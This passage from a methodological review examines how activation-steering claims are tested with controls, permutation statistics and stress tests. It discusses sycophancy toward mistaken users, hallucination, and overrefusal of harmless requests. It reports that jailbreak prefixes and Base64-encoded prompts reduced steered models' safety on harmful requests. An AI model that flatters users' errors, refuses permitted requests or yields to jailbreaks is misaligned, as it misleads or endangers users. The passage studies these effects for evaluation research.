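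The mathematics loss is more than three times the limit, although every nonzero setting had met that limit on the protected tests. The intervals supported a loss in only 14 of the 56 conditions, which is weak evidence that the other 42 are safe. If steering changes 20% of 64 answers, the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way, so the test would often miss a typical loss of 10 points.

The form of the tests may explain the gap. In the protected tests, the model compares answers that are already written, while in GSM8K it has to write out a solution with the vector added at every token, so small errors can build up. Stronger steering also did more damage. Across the 56 conditions, the rank correlation between the residual-norm fraction and the loss was 0.82 for WikiText-2 and 0.57 for GSM8K.

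### Other topics and free text

New questions from the same dataset share its topics and format, so they test transfer only weakly. Luo and colleagues cite *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that steering vectors are brittle when prompts change.

Raj tested whether sycophancy directions transfer between topics, applying directions built from questions about language-technology research to political questions, and vice versa. The effect on the other topic had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions, and the interval excluded zero in nine of those 14. Among the nine conditions with a reliable effect on the topic the direction was built from, the median share of that effect that carried over to the other topic was 46.5%.

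The results behind that median vary widely. In Llama 2, steering away from sycophancy with the research direction had an effect of 0.132 on research questions and 0.008 on political ones. In Mistral, the same kind of steering reduced sycophancy on research questions but increased it on political ones. In Llama 3.1, a direction built from political questions had more than twice the effect on research questions that it had on political ones. Even this test isn't fully independent of the new topic, because Raj had chosen the layers and coefficients using a mixture of both topics.

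The free-text tests differed more from the data used to select the settings. In these tests, the hallucination settings increased hallucination whether the steering coefficient was positive or negative, and the refusal settings reduced refusal but failed to increase it. The judge's average refusal score out of 4 was 2.62 without steering, 2.25 when steering away from refusal and 2.51 when steering toward it.

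These averages leave out some of the worst failures. When Llama 3.1 was steered away from refusal, its answers to seven of 24 prompts had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The same happened on five of 24 prompts when it was steered toward hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions before judging, which keeps the comparison fair but limits the averages to prompts on which the steered model finished its answer.

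### A new bank of facts

Luo and colleagues replaced the questions with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They used 512 examples to build directions and 1,024 others to confirm them, keeping the off-target KL at about 0.1, as before.

On the new questions, steering Qwen3-14B along the direction raised the margin between the two answers by 0.37 (99% lower bound 0.32), compared with 4.23 on the original sycophancy questions. Steering in reverse lowered the margin on the new questions by 0.90. In Gemma-3-27B, steering along the direction lowered the margin by 0.13, and steering in reverse also lowered it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not meet the criteria for margin, and no model met those for accuracy.

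A margin can rise without changing any answers. If the correct answer trails by 2 logits and steering adds 0.37, the model is still wrong. This seems to have happened in Qwen. The accuracy tests for the direction and its reverse gave p-values of 0.6875 and 0.8125. A one-sided sign test gives exactly the first value when four answers change between right and wrong, two each way, and exactly the second when five change, two of them in the predicted direction. If Luo and colleagues used such a test, steering changed the correctness of about half a percent of the 1,024 answers.

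The steering may therefore have been too weak to affect accuracy. A KL of 0.1 is useful for comparing directions at equal disturbance, but it was not chosen to change the model's answers. Weak steering does not explain the Gemma result as easily, because there the direction moved the margin the wrong way.

### Correcting users or contradicting them

Luo and colleagues tested whether steering makes a model correct users' mistakes or merely contradict users. They used mirrored prompts, which pair a mistaken user with a correct one, based on 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. A direction passed if the lower bound of the interval for the change in score was above zero with the mistaken user and at least −0.10 with the correct one.

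The researchers scored the answers in two ways, by comparing complete response choices and by comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect continuations. Only Qwen passed, and only with response choices. Its score rose by 3.06 when the user was correct, so a habit of contradicting the user can't explain the result. As before, the margin improved but the number of correct answers did not. It fell from 51 to 50 of 64 when the user was mistaken and stayed at 63 when the user was correct.

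The other three combinations failed because steering lowered the score when the user was correct. The vector may make the model more likely to contradict the user, since the desired answers in the example pairs always began with "No".

Human ratings of free text reversed the ranking of the two models. Three raters judged whether each answer stated the correct fact.

| Model | Change with mistaken user (99% lower bound) | Change with correct user (99% lower bound) | Result |
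|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.016 (−0.094) | 0.000 (0.000) | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.172 (+0.047) | +0.031 (−0.063) | Pass |

With 64 facts, a change of 0.172 means a net gain of 11 correct answers, and 0.016 means a gain of one. DeepSeek had failed under both automatic scoring methods, so screening models with them would have excluded the one in which steering improved the text.

However, one model passing and the other failing doesn't establish that the models differ. The lower bounds imply a standard error of about 0.05 for each gain, so the difference of 0.156 between the gains is about 2.2 times its own standard error, just short of the 99% standard that Luo and colleagues applied to each model. A 64-token limit also cut off nearly all the answers, so the ratings apply to openings, not to complete explanations.

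### One setting under several kinds of stress

A deployed steered model will receive prompts its developers never tried, and nobody will retune the coefficient for each one. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) imitate these conditions by choosing one coefficient for each model and method on held-out data and keeping it for every later test. They test CAA, two methods based on principal components, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which here steers along a direction from a linear classifier.

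Each method faces three gates, with thresholds fixed on separate development data:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the variance of the effect between questions must not exceed 0.02.
- **Utility.** Average accuracy on four general tests may fall by at most 2 points.
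- **Robustness.** Under the worst stress, the probability of the target answer must be at least 80% of its value on ordinary prompts.

The published profile covers CAA and ITI on refusal in four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. CAA passed the utility gate in all four models, and ITI passed it in none. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, ITI lowered general accuracy by 11.3 points, while CAA raised it by 1.5. But the formal rule for choosing the coefficient maximizes control without limiting the loss of utility, so a weaker ITI setting, of the kind Raj's procedure searches for, might have passed the utility gate.

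The stress results for CAA show why the choice of baseline matters. The values are average probabilities of the target answer.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, no steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary prompts, steering | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Vector built from 10% of the data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
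| Prompt assigns a role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Options called 1 and 2, not A and B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Prompt imposes a standpoint | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Question encoded in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A vector built from a tenth of the data worked about as well as the original. The role prompt and the new option names had mixed effects. Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, brought every model close to 0.50.

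The models may have been unable to read the Base64 questions and guessed between the two options, which would give about 0.50 with or without steering. This explanation is simpler than that of Ding and colleagues, who treat the Base64 result as evidence that steering is brittle. The robustness measure can't distinguish the two explanations because it divides the steered score under stress by the steered score on ordinary prompts, without using the unsteered score under stress. For the same reason, it can't rule out that the role prompt alone raised refusal in Llama-2-13B-Chat.

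The measure also favors weak steering. A model that guesses under stress scores about 0.50, which is at least 80% of its ordinary score only if that score was 0.625 or lower. Gemma with CAA, the only combination that passed the robustness gate, fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83%. A method that meets the control gate's minimum of 0.70 and then falls to 0.50 keeps at most 71%, so no method can pass both gates on a model that can't decode the question. Running the model with and without steering under each kind of stress, and reporting the difference, would solve both problems.

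### Side effects that appear only under attack

Steering can change behaviours closely related to the target behaviour, and general tests are unlikely to reveal these side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) studies overrefusal, in which a chat model rejects harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because they sound dangerous. Steering should remove these refusals without making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

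They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it still does so when the inputs change. They note that earlier work, including that of Tan, Chanin and colleagues, tested whether the intended effect carries over to new inputs, but not whether side effects remain absent on those inputs.

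Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models. They chose each coefficient to maximize compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, so this criterion already penalized unsafe steering. The training examples also included harmful requests paired with refusals. They then put jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, in front of the harmful requests. The table gives the results for difference-in-means. Safety is 1 minus a harm score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

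| Model | Gain in compliance with harmless requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.08 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.18 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety with jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30. General abilities mostly held up, so most of these settings would have passed the usual checks.

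Plain harmful requests may be an insensitive test, because models refuse most of them by a wide margin. If the tendency to refuse is normally distributed with the same spread for plain requests and jailbreaks, and steering lowers it equally for both, the drop in safety from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain requests in Llama-3.1-8B would predict a drop from 0.55 to 0.39 with jailbreaks. The measured value was 0.27. In Llama-3.2-3B, the prediction is 0.81 and the measured value 0.77, so an equal shift explains most of the loss. It explains little of the loss in Qwen (0.56 predicted, 0.44 measured) and none in Gemma, where safety on plain requests improved.

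Goyal and Daumé offer a possible explanation for the remaining loss. In layer 20 of the Qwen model, harmful requests with jailbreaks produced activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply with requests in that region would affect both. They base this on a two-dimensional projection of one layer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The same pattern appeared when they steered models to rely on a supplied text rather than memory. The models followed relevant text more faithfully and could still answer from memory when there was no text, but irrelevant text misled them more easily.

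Goyal and Daumé warn that the obvious remedy, adding jailbreaks to the selection data, may not protect against new attacks. Those jailbreaks could then no longer serve as a test, so the experimenter would have to confirm the new setting with attacks of a different kind.

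## What to conclude when a control fails

A control can fail because the steering claim is false or because the experiment could not test it. A claim is established if it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. It is refuted if the test would probably have detected the effect, but the effect is absent or too small to matter. In every other case, the claim is not established but may still be true.

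Suppose a researcher decides in advance that a concept direction has to beat random directions by at least 0.5 points on a judge's scale. A 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.4 for the advantage establishes the claim, and an interval of −0.2 to 0.3 refutes it. An interval of −0.3 to 1.5 is inconclusive. The last two results have p-values above 0.05, so reporting both only as "not significant" hides the difference between them.

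A failed negative control casts doubt on the successes, because they might have happened without the concept direction. If a positive control fails, the experiment may be unable to detect success, so its failures are doubtful.

### Random directions move the score as much

When a control direction raises the score as well as the concept direction, the score may respond to any disturbance, the coefficient may be so large that every direction breaks the text, or the concept vector may be mostly noise. Both gains may also come from noisy scores, with neither direction working.

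If neither the concept direction nor the random directions beat the unsteered model on new prompts, there is no effect to explain. If both do, the researcher can test each random direction again with its sign reversed. A score that rises for both signs is responding to disturbance in general. Lowering the coefficient shows whether the concept direction still has an effect when the random ones no longer do. If it doesn't, rebuilding the concept vector from more or better-matched examples shows whether the original was mostly noise.

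*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) chooses the layer, strength and token positions on validation data, and notes that this search can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages, vectors for each language scored 65.87 and random vectors of the same length scored 62.43. The language vectors did better in 10 of 12 languages (p ≈ 0.04, two-sided sign test). This is moderate evidence for an effect specific to the language vectors, but only 3.4 points of any improvement over the unsteered model can be attributed to it.

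*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a much clearer result from steering Gemma-2-9B toward using analogies. Random vectors of equal length left the overall score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

If random directions reliably match the concept direction's effect, steering still works, but the effect isn't specific to that vector at that layer and coefficient. A better vector might have a specific effect, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks a direction for the concept.

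### A control built from the same data does as well

Shuffled or sign-randomized directions can match the concept direction's effect because they overlap with it, or because the labels contribute nothing beyond what the texts already share. The cosines between the matching draws and the concept direction help distinguish these explanations. If only draws with high cosines match, the control still contains much of the concept direction, and the result does not establish specificity. If draws with cosines near zero also match, the labels added little, and the result refutes specificity at that setting.

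The only draws that beat the sycophancy vector of Luo and colleagues were closely aligned with it, so their result belongs in the "not established" category. This overlap doesn't make the p-value wrong. The p-value assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the concept had no effect, each example pair could equally well have had its labels swapped. The desired answers all began with "No", so we can't tell from the data whether this assumption holds for the opening word.

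### Another concept's direction does as well

A control direction may change the score because its concept is related to the target concept, or because the score rewards something that both directions change, such as longer answers. To tell which, the researcher needs to test several control concepts and predict the result for each beforehand. If only a related concept changes the score, the researcher has to broaden the claim to whatever the two concepts share. If several unrelated concepts change it, the effect is not specific to the target concept.

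In Shih and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, the past-tense vector produced 54% of the reference effect and a random direction produced 18%, but three other structured directions produced 61% to 67%. Two of the three came from the same past-tense prompts, so their effects are not evidence against a past-tense effect. The third was the vector for a different task. Its effect was at least as large as the past-tense vector's, which is strong evidence that the effect was not specific to the past-tense vector at that strength. In Llama, no comparison direction produced more than 9%.

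The Qwen result could be due to steering too strongly. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct and shuffled examples. Scaled down to that typical length, it had almost no effect. Testing lengths in between would show whether shortening the vector makes its effect specific before the effect disappears.

A researcher can't replace these tests with a cosine similarity, or infer one concept's effect on another from the reverse effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward each behaviour changed others in three models. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

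### Negation does not reverse the effect

The scores with both signs and without steering usually suggest the cause. These values are invented:

| Score with −v | Unsteered | Score with +v | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | The effect reverses as expected |
| 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Most of the gain comes from general disturbance |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | The score was already at its minimum |
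| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | The vector works, but in the wrong direction |

If the score is already at its minimum without steering, subtracting the vector can't lower it, so the test needs prompts that normally bring out the concept. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, subtracting the vector on prompts that invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. If adding and subtracting the vector both raise the score even on suitable prompts, the result refutes the claim of directional control, although steering still has an effect.

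In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found cases like the last row in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Some of these vectors distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it very well, yet adding them consistently suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it.

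They also identify such vectors without generating text, by steering one head and checking how the activations move in later heads that also detect the concept. A normal vector moves these activations toward the concept, and an inverted one moves them away. Flipping the sign of the vectors identified this way improved the results of inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

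If a vector is inverted, the experimenter can control the behaviour with it, but adding the vector does not promote the behaviour as claimed. The evidence of inversion comes from single attention heads, so it is unclear how often directions in the whole residual stream are inverted. A researcher who picks the sign after seeing the scores gives a useless vector two chances to pass, which roughly doubles a 5% false-pass rate, so the chosen sign needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

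### The concept appears at a coefficient of zero

If unsteered answers score high for a concept, the prompts may elicit it, the model may tend to express it anyway, the judge may wrongly detect it in neutral text, or the steering code may still be active. Running the model with the steering code removed tests the last explanation, since the next-token probabilities should stay the same if steering was already off. Human ratings of the unsteered answers test the judge, and a different set of prompts helps distinguish the model's general tendency from the effect of the original prompts.

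A high baseline also limits the effect a test can detect. If 95 of 100 answers already express the concept, steering can improve only five. Even if it improves all five and makes no other answer worse, a two-sided sign test gives p ≈ 0.063. Such a concept can't pass at the 5% level, so its failure is not evidence that the model resists steering. Harder prompts or a finer score may leave more room for an effect.

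### The positive control fails

If steering fails even for a concept that normally works, the researcher should first check whether a very large coefficient changes the next-token probabilities at all. If it doesn't, the vector is not reaching the model, perhaps because the layer index or token position is wrong. If the probabilities change but the score doesn't, the problem may be the layer, strength, vector or readout.

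To narrow down the cause of the failure, the researcher can prompt the model in plain words to express the concept and score the answers in the same way. If prompting succeeds, the model can express the concept and the judge can recognize it, so the fault lies in the steering. Gemma-2-9B's results on exact concepts in SteerEval fit this pattern, since prompting worked and difference-in-means steering did not. If prompting also fails, people can read the answers to find out whether the model failed to express the concept or the judge failed to recognize it. Prompting doesn't run the steering code, so it can't replace a steered positive control.

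Failures on other concepts can't be interpreted until the positive control passes. Successes may still be valid if their negative controls behave as expected, because a test that misses a real effect doesn't necessarily produce false positives.

### How many control draws a test needs

Suppose b of B control directions do at least as well as the concept direction. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

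If the concept direction were just another draw from the control family, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), so no smaller p-value is possible:

| Control draws | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 320 | 0.0031 |

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) warns against using b/B, the fraction of random draws that score at least as high as the tested direction, because it can be exactly zero. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, a useless direction passes if it ranks first or second among the 21, which happens 9.5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (b + 1)/(B + 1) is exact if the permutations all differ from each other and from the original labelling. Repeats are very unlikely with hundreds of example pairs, but six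 pairs allow only 64 patterns of flips.

In the audit of 17 models, Wu and colleagues used five random directions. A useless direction would beat all five one time in six, so this comparison can't establish specificity for any single concept at the 5% level. It can still support a claim about the whole list. Among 24 useless, independent directions, about four would beat all five random directions, so 19 doing so would be far more than expected by chance.

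Raj compared each setting's gain with the 97.5th percentile of 20 draws. With the usual interpolation, that percentile lies between the two highest draws, so a useless direction would exceed it 4.8% to 9.5% of the time rather than the intended 2.5%. That would give 5 to 10 false passes in 109 settings, well below the 79 to 105 passes in the three control families. Because of the higher false-pass rate, Raj treats the counts as descriptive and does not call them significance tests.

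More control draws make smaller p-values possible, but making the score more precise takes more prompts or concepts. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For an approximately normal estimate and a two-sided 5% test, 80% power requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error. In the audit, the published interval for the slope with model size implies a standard error of about 0.21, so the test could reliably detect only slopes of about 0.6 or more per doubling.

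### Testing many concepts

If none of 500 concepts can be steered and each is tested at the 5% level, about 25 will pass by chance. If 60 pass, up to about 25 of them could be false positives, and we can't tell which ones from the list of passes alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper points out that several methods for interpreting AI models also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It recommends running the whole analysis on a system that lacks the relevant mechanism. A steering study can use made-up concepts for this. If 6 of 50 made-up concepts pass, the false-pass rate is about 12%, whatever threshold the researcher intended.

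Holm correction limits the chance that any test passes falsely. The researcher sorts k p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by k, the next by k − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the larger value replaces it. A test passes if its adjusted value is below the threshold.

Correcting for 500 concepts requires many draws. With B draws per concept, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 500/(B + 1), which is below 0.05 only when B is at least 10,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can work with fewer draws. It limits the expected share of false passes among all passes by comparing the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05·i/500. If 100 concepts beat every control draw, 99 draws per concept are enough for all 100 to pass.

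Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help if the p-values themselves are wrong. With 20 draws per concept, p-values computed as b/B would be zero for about 24 of 500 useless concepts, and they would stay zero after a Bonferroni correction multiplied them by 500.

### The STEERCHECK decision rule

Luo and colleagues test both the average effect and the effect on the worst-affected questions for each of their three control families. They define the second as the seventh-lowest of 128 changes. All six comparisons must pass at the 1% level, with Holm correction across the three families.

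The first screen could not have met the 0.01 threshold because it used only 100 draws per family. Even if the concept direction beat every draw, each p-value would be 1/101, and Holm correction would raise the smallest to 3/101 = 0.0297. Meeting the threshold takes at least 300 draws, and the main test used 320.

In that test, the p-values for the average effect were 1/321 against the isotropic directions, 1/321 against the subspace directions and 5/321 against the sign-randomized directions. Four sign-randomized directions had a larger average effect than the sycophancy vector. The corrected p-values were 0.0093, 0.0093 and 0.0156, so the comparison with sign-randomized directions failed. It would have passed if only two of those directions had exceeded the sycophancy vector.

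Holm correction is stricter than the joint claim requires. If the claim is false, at least one of the six comparisons has no real effect to detect, and that comparison passes at most 1% of the time. All six therefore pass at most 1% of the time, even without correction. Holm correction is useful for claims about individual families, but omitting it would not have changed the conclusion here, because 5/321 is already above 0.01.

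Requiring every component to pass reduces statistical power. If six independent components each have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, all six pass only 53% of the time. If one component fails, the joint claim is not established, but the components that passed still support narrower claims, such as the sycophancy vector's advantage over isotropic directions.

The comparisons for the worst-affected questions failed in all three families, with adjusted p-values of 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. If the p-values are in the paper's usual order, undoing the correction shows that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions had a seventh-lowest effect at least as high as the sycophancy vector's −1.5 logits. Luo and colleagues call the result a failure to establish the claim, because they don't know the statistical power of this component. But the result was far from passing, and more control draws would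 be unlikely to change it. Isotropic directions have weaker effects overall, which may make them less harmful on the worst questions.

### Could the test have passed?

To show that a direction can pass, Luo and colleagues later ran two positive controls in each of two models. One steered the model to continue English text in French, and the other reduced toxic language. They used 512 test items and 999 draws per family, and used the 26th-lowest change to measure the effect on the worst-affected items.

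| Model | Control | Average effect | 26th-lowest change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | English to French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | English to French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.285 | Not established |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.611 | Pass |

These results show that the rule can be satisfied, even for the worst-affected items. The original sycophancy test had a quarter as many items and used a different scheme for flipping signs, so these results don't show how likely it was to detect a real effect.

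None of the three passes survived a sensitivity check at Γ = 1.10. In the usual definition, Γ limits how far the odds of the two possible orderings of a pair may depart from even. At 1.10, the probability of one ordering can be as high as 52.4%. This small bias can matter because it accumulates over many pairs. With 500 independent pairs, it would produce about 24 more correctly ordered pairs than reversed ones, compared with a standard deviation of 22. Typical control directions would then lean noticeably toward the concept. The passes are therefore conditional on almost perfectly exchangeable pairs, but failing the check doesn't refute them, since Luo and colleagues describe it as conservative.

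### Calibrating a test with implanted directions

Another way to measure a test's sensitivity is to give it directions whose strength is known. Let ĝ be the gradient of the behaviour score and n̂ a random direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. An implanted direction with cosine t to the gradient is

v(t) = L·(t·ĝ + √(1 − t²)·n̂)

where L is the length of the real concept vector. The researcher adjusts each implant's coefficient to the same off-target KL, runs the test and records the smallest t that it reliably detects.

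Luo and colleagues used four random seeds per level. They counted a level as detected if at least three of the four implants exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families, with 100 draws in each. The table also shows whether the average effect exceeded 2.78, the highest effect among the 320 isotropic draws in the main test.

| Cosine with gradient | Average effect | Above every isotropic draw | Detected against all three families |
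|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.70 | No | No |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | No | No |
| 0.07 | 2.92 | Yes | No |
| 0.10 | 3.42 | Yes | No |
| 0.15 | 3.94 | Yes | No |
| 0.20 | 4.27 | Yes | Yes |

The sycophancy vector has a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient. The screen missed implants of nearly the same strength, and the main test used a stricter rule. The vector's failure against all three control families is therefore weak evidence against it. Isotropic controls are much easier to beat, so a failure against them would have been far more informative.

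The calibration covers only the average effect, so the power for the worst-affected questions is unknown. Implants also follow the score's gradient and may not represent any concept. They show whether a test would detect a change in the score, but not whether the score measures the right thing.

### From a failed control to a revised claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a vector makes a model more optimistic. The judge's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, rises from 1.6 to 2.6 at a coefficient of 6. Of 20 random directions with the same off-target KL, two raise the rating by at least 1.0, so p = 3/21 ≈ 0.14, and the researcher has not shown that the effect is specific to this vector.

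The researcher then subtracts the vector, and the rating rises to 2.0. The formulas used earlier for Raj's results give a directional part of the gain of 0.3 and a sign-independent part of 0.7. The steered answers are short and vague, and they leave out most of the practical difficulties that the unsteered answers mention. The judge appears to score this loss of detail as optimism.

On a separate set of prompts, the researcher finds that a coefficient of 3 keeps the answers detailed. On 200 new prompts, adding the vector at this strength raises the rating by 0.5 and subtracting it lowers the rating by 0.4. None of 99 new random directions raises the rating by as much as 0.5, so p = 0.01. Holm correction for the two attempts gives p = 0.02. Directions for formality and confidence change the rating by less than 0.1, but a direction for friendliness raises it by 0.35.

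The revised claim is that, at a coefficient of 3, the vector raises rated optimism on new prompts by 0.5 points, more than any of 99 random directions. Steering toward friendliness raises optimism 70% as much, so the vector may represent a generally positive tone. The report should also include the failed test at a coefficient of 6, so that readers know why the coefficient was lowered and why they shouldn't raise it.

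### What a failure invalidates

A failed control can cast doubt on one concept or on many, depending on the cause. A high baseline, poor example texts or an inverted vector affects only one concept, so the other results remain valid. If the steering code still changes the output when the coefficient is zero, or the judge gives incoherent text high scores, every result that relies on that code or judge is in doubt. If random directions perform as well as the concept direction for one concept out of 50, the researcher can mark that concept as not established. If this happens for most of the 50, the score or the coefficient range is the more likely cause, and the evaluation needs to be repeated.

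A concept that fails should also stay in the denominator. If 30 of 50 concepts pass, 10 fail and 10 can't be tested because of high baselines, the report should give all three numbers. Dropping the untestable concepts gives a pass rate of 75%, while counting them as failures gives 60%. Readers can't tell from either rate alone that a fifth of the concepts were untestable.

Leaving failed runs unpublished makes the remaining results look more reliable than they are. Suppose researchers test 100 vectors, of which 10 have a specific effect, with 80% power and a 5% false-pass rate. They can expect eight true passes and 4.5 false ones. If they publish only the passes, about 36% of the published vectors will have no specific effect, and readers will have no way to estimate that share. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology responded to such problems partly with preregistration,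 in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the results.

Luo and colleagues preregistered their decision rules and kept a record of failed and abandoned runs. The record includes an earlier study in which both expected effects had the wrong sign, and a planned test they stopped because its simulated power was 0.887, below their minimum of 0.90. They also disclose that they corrected their analysis code after seeing outputs. Other researchers can use such a record to see how many attempts preceded each pass and to avoid repeating a test that was too small.
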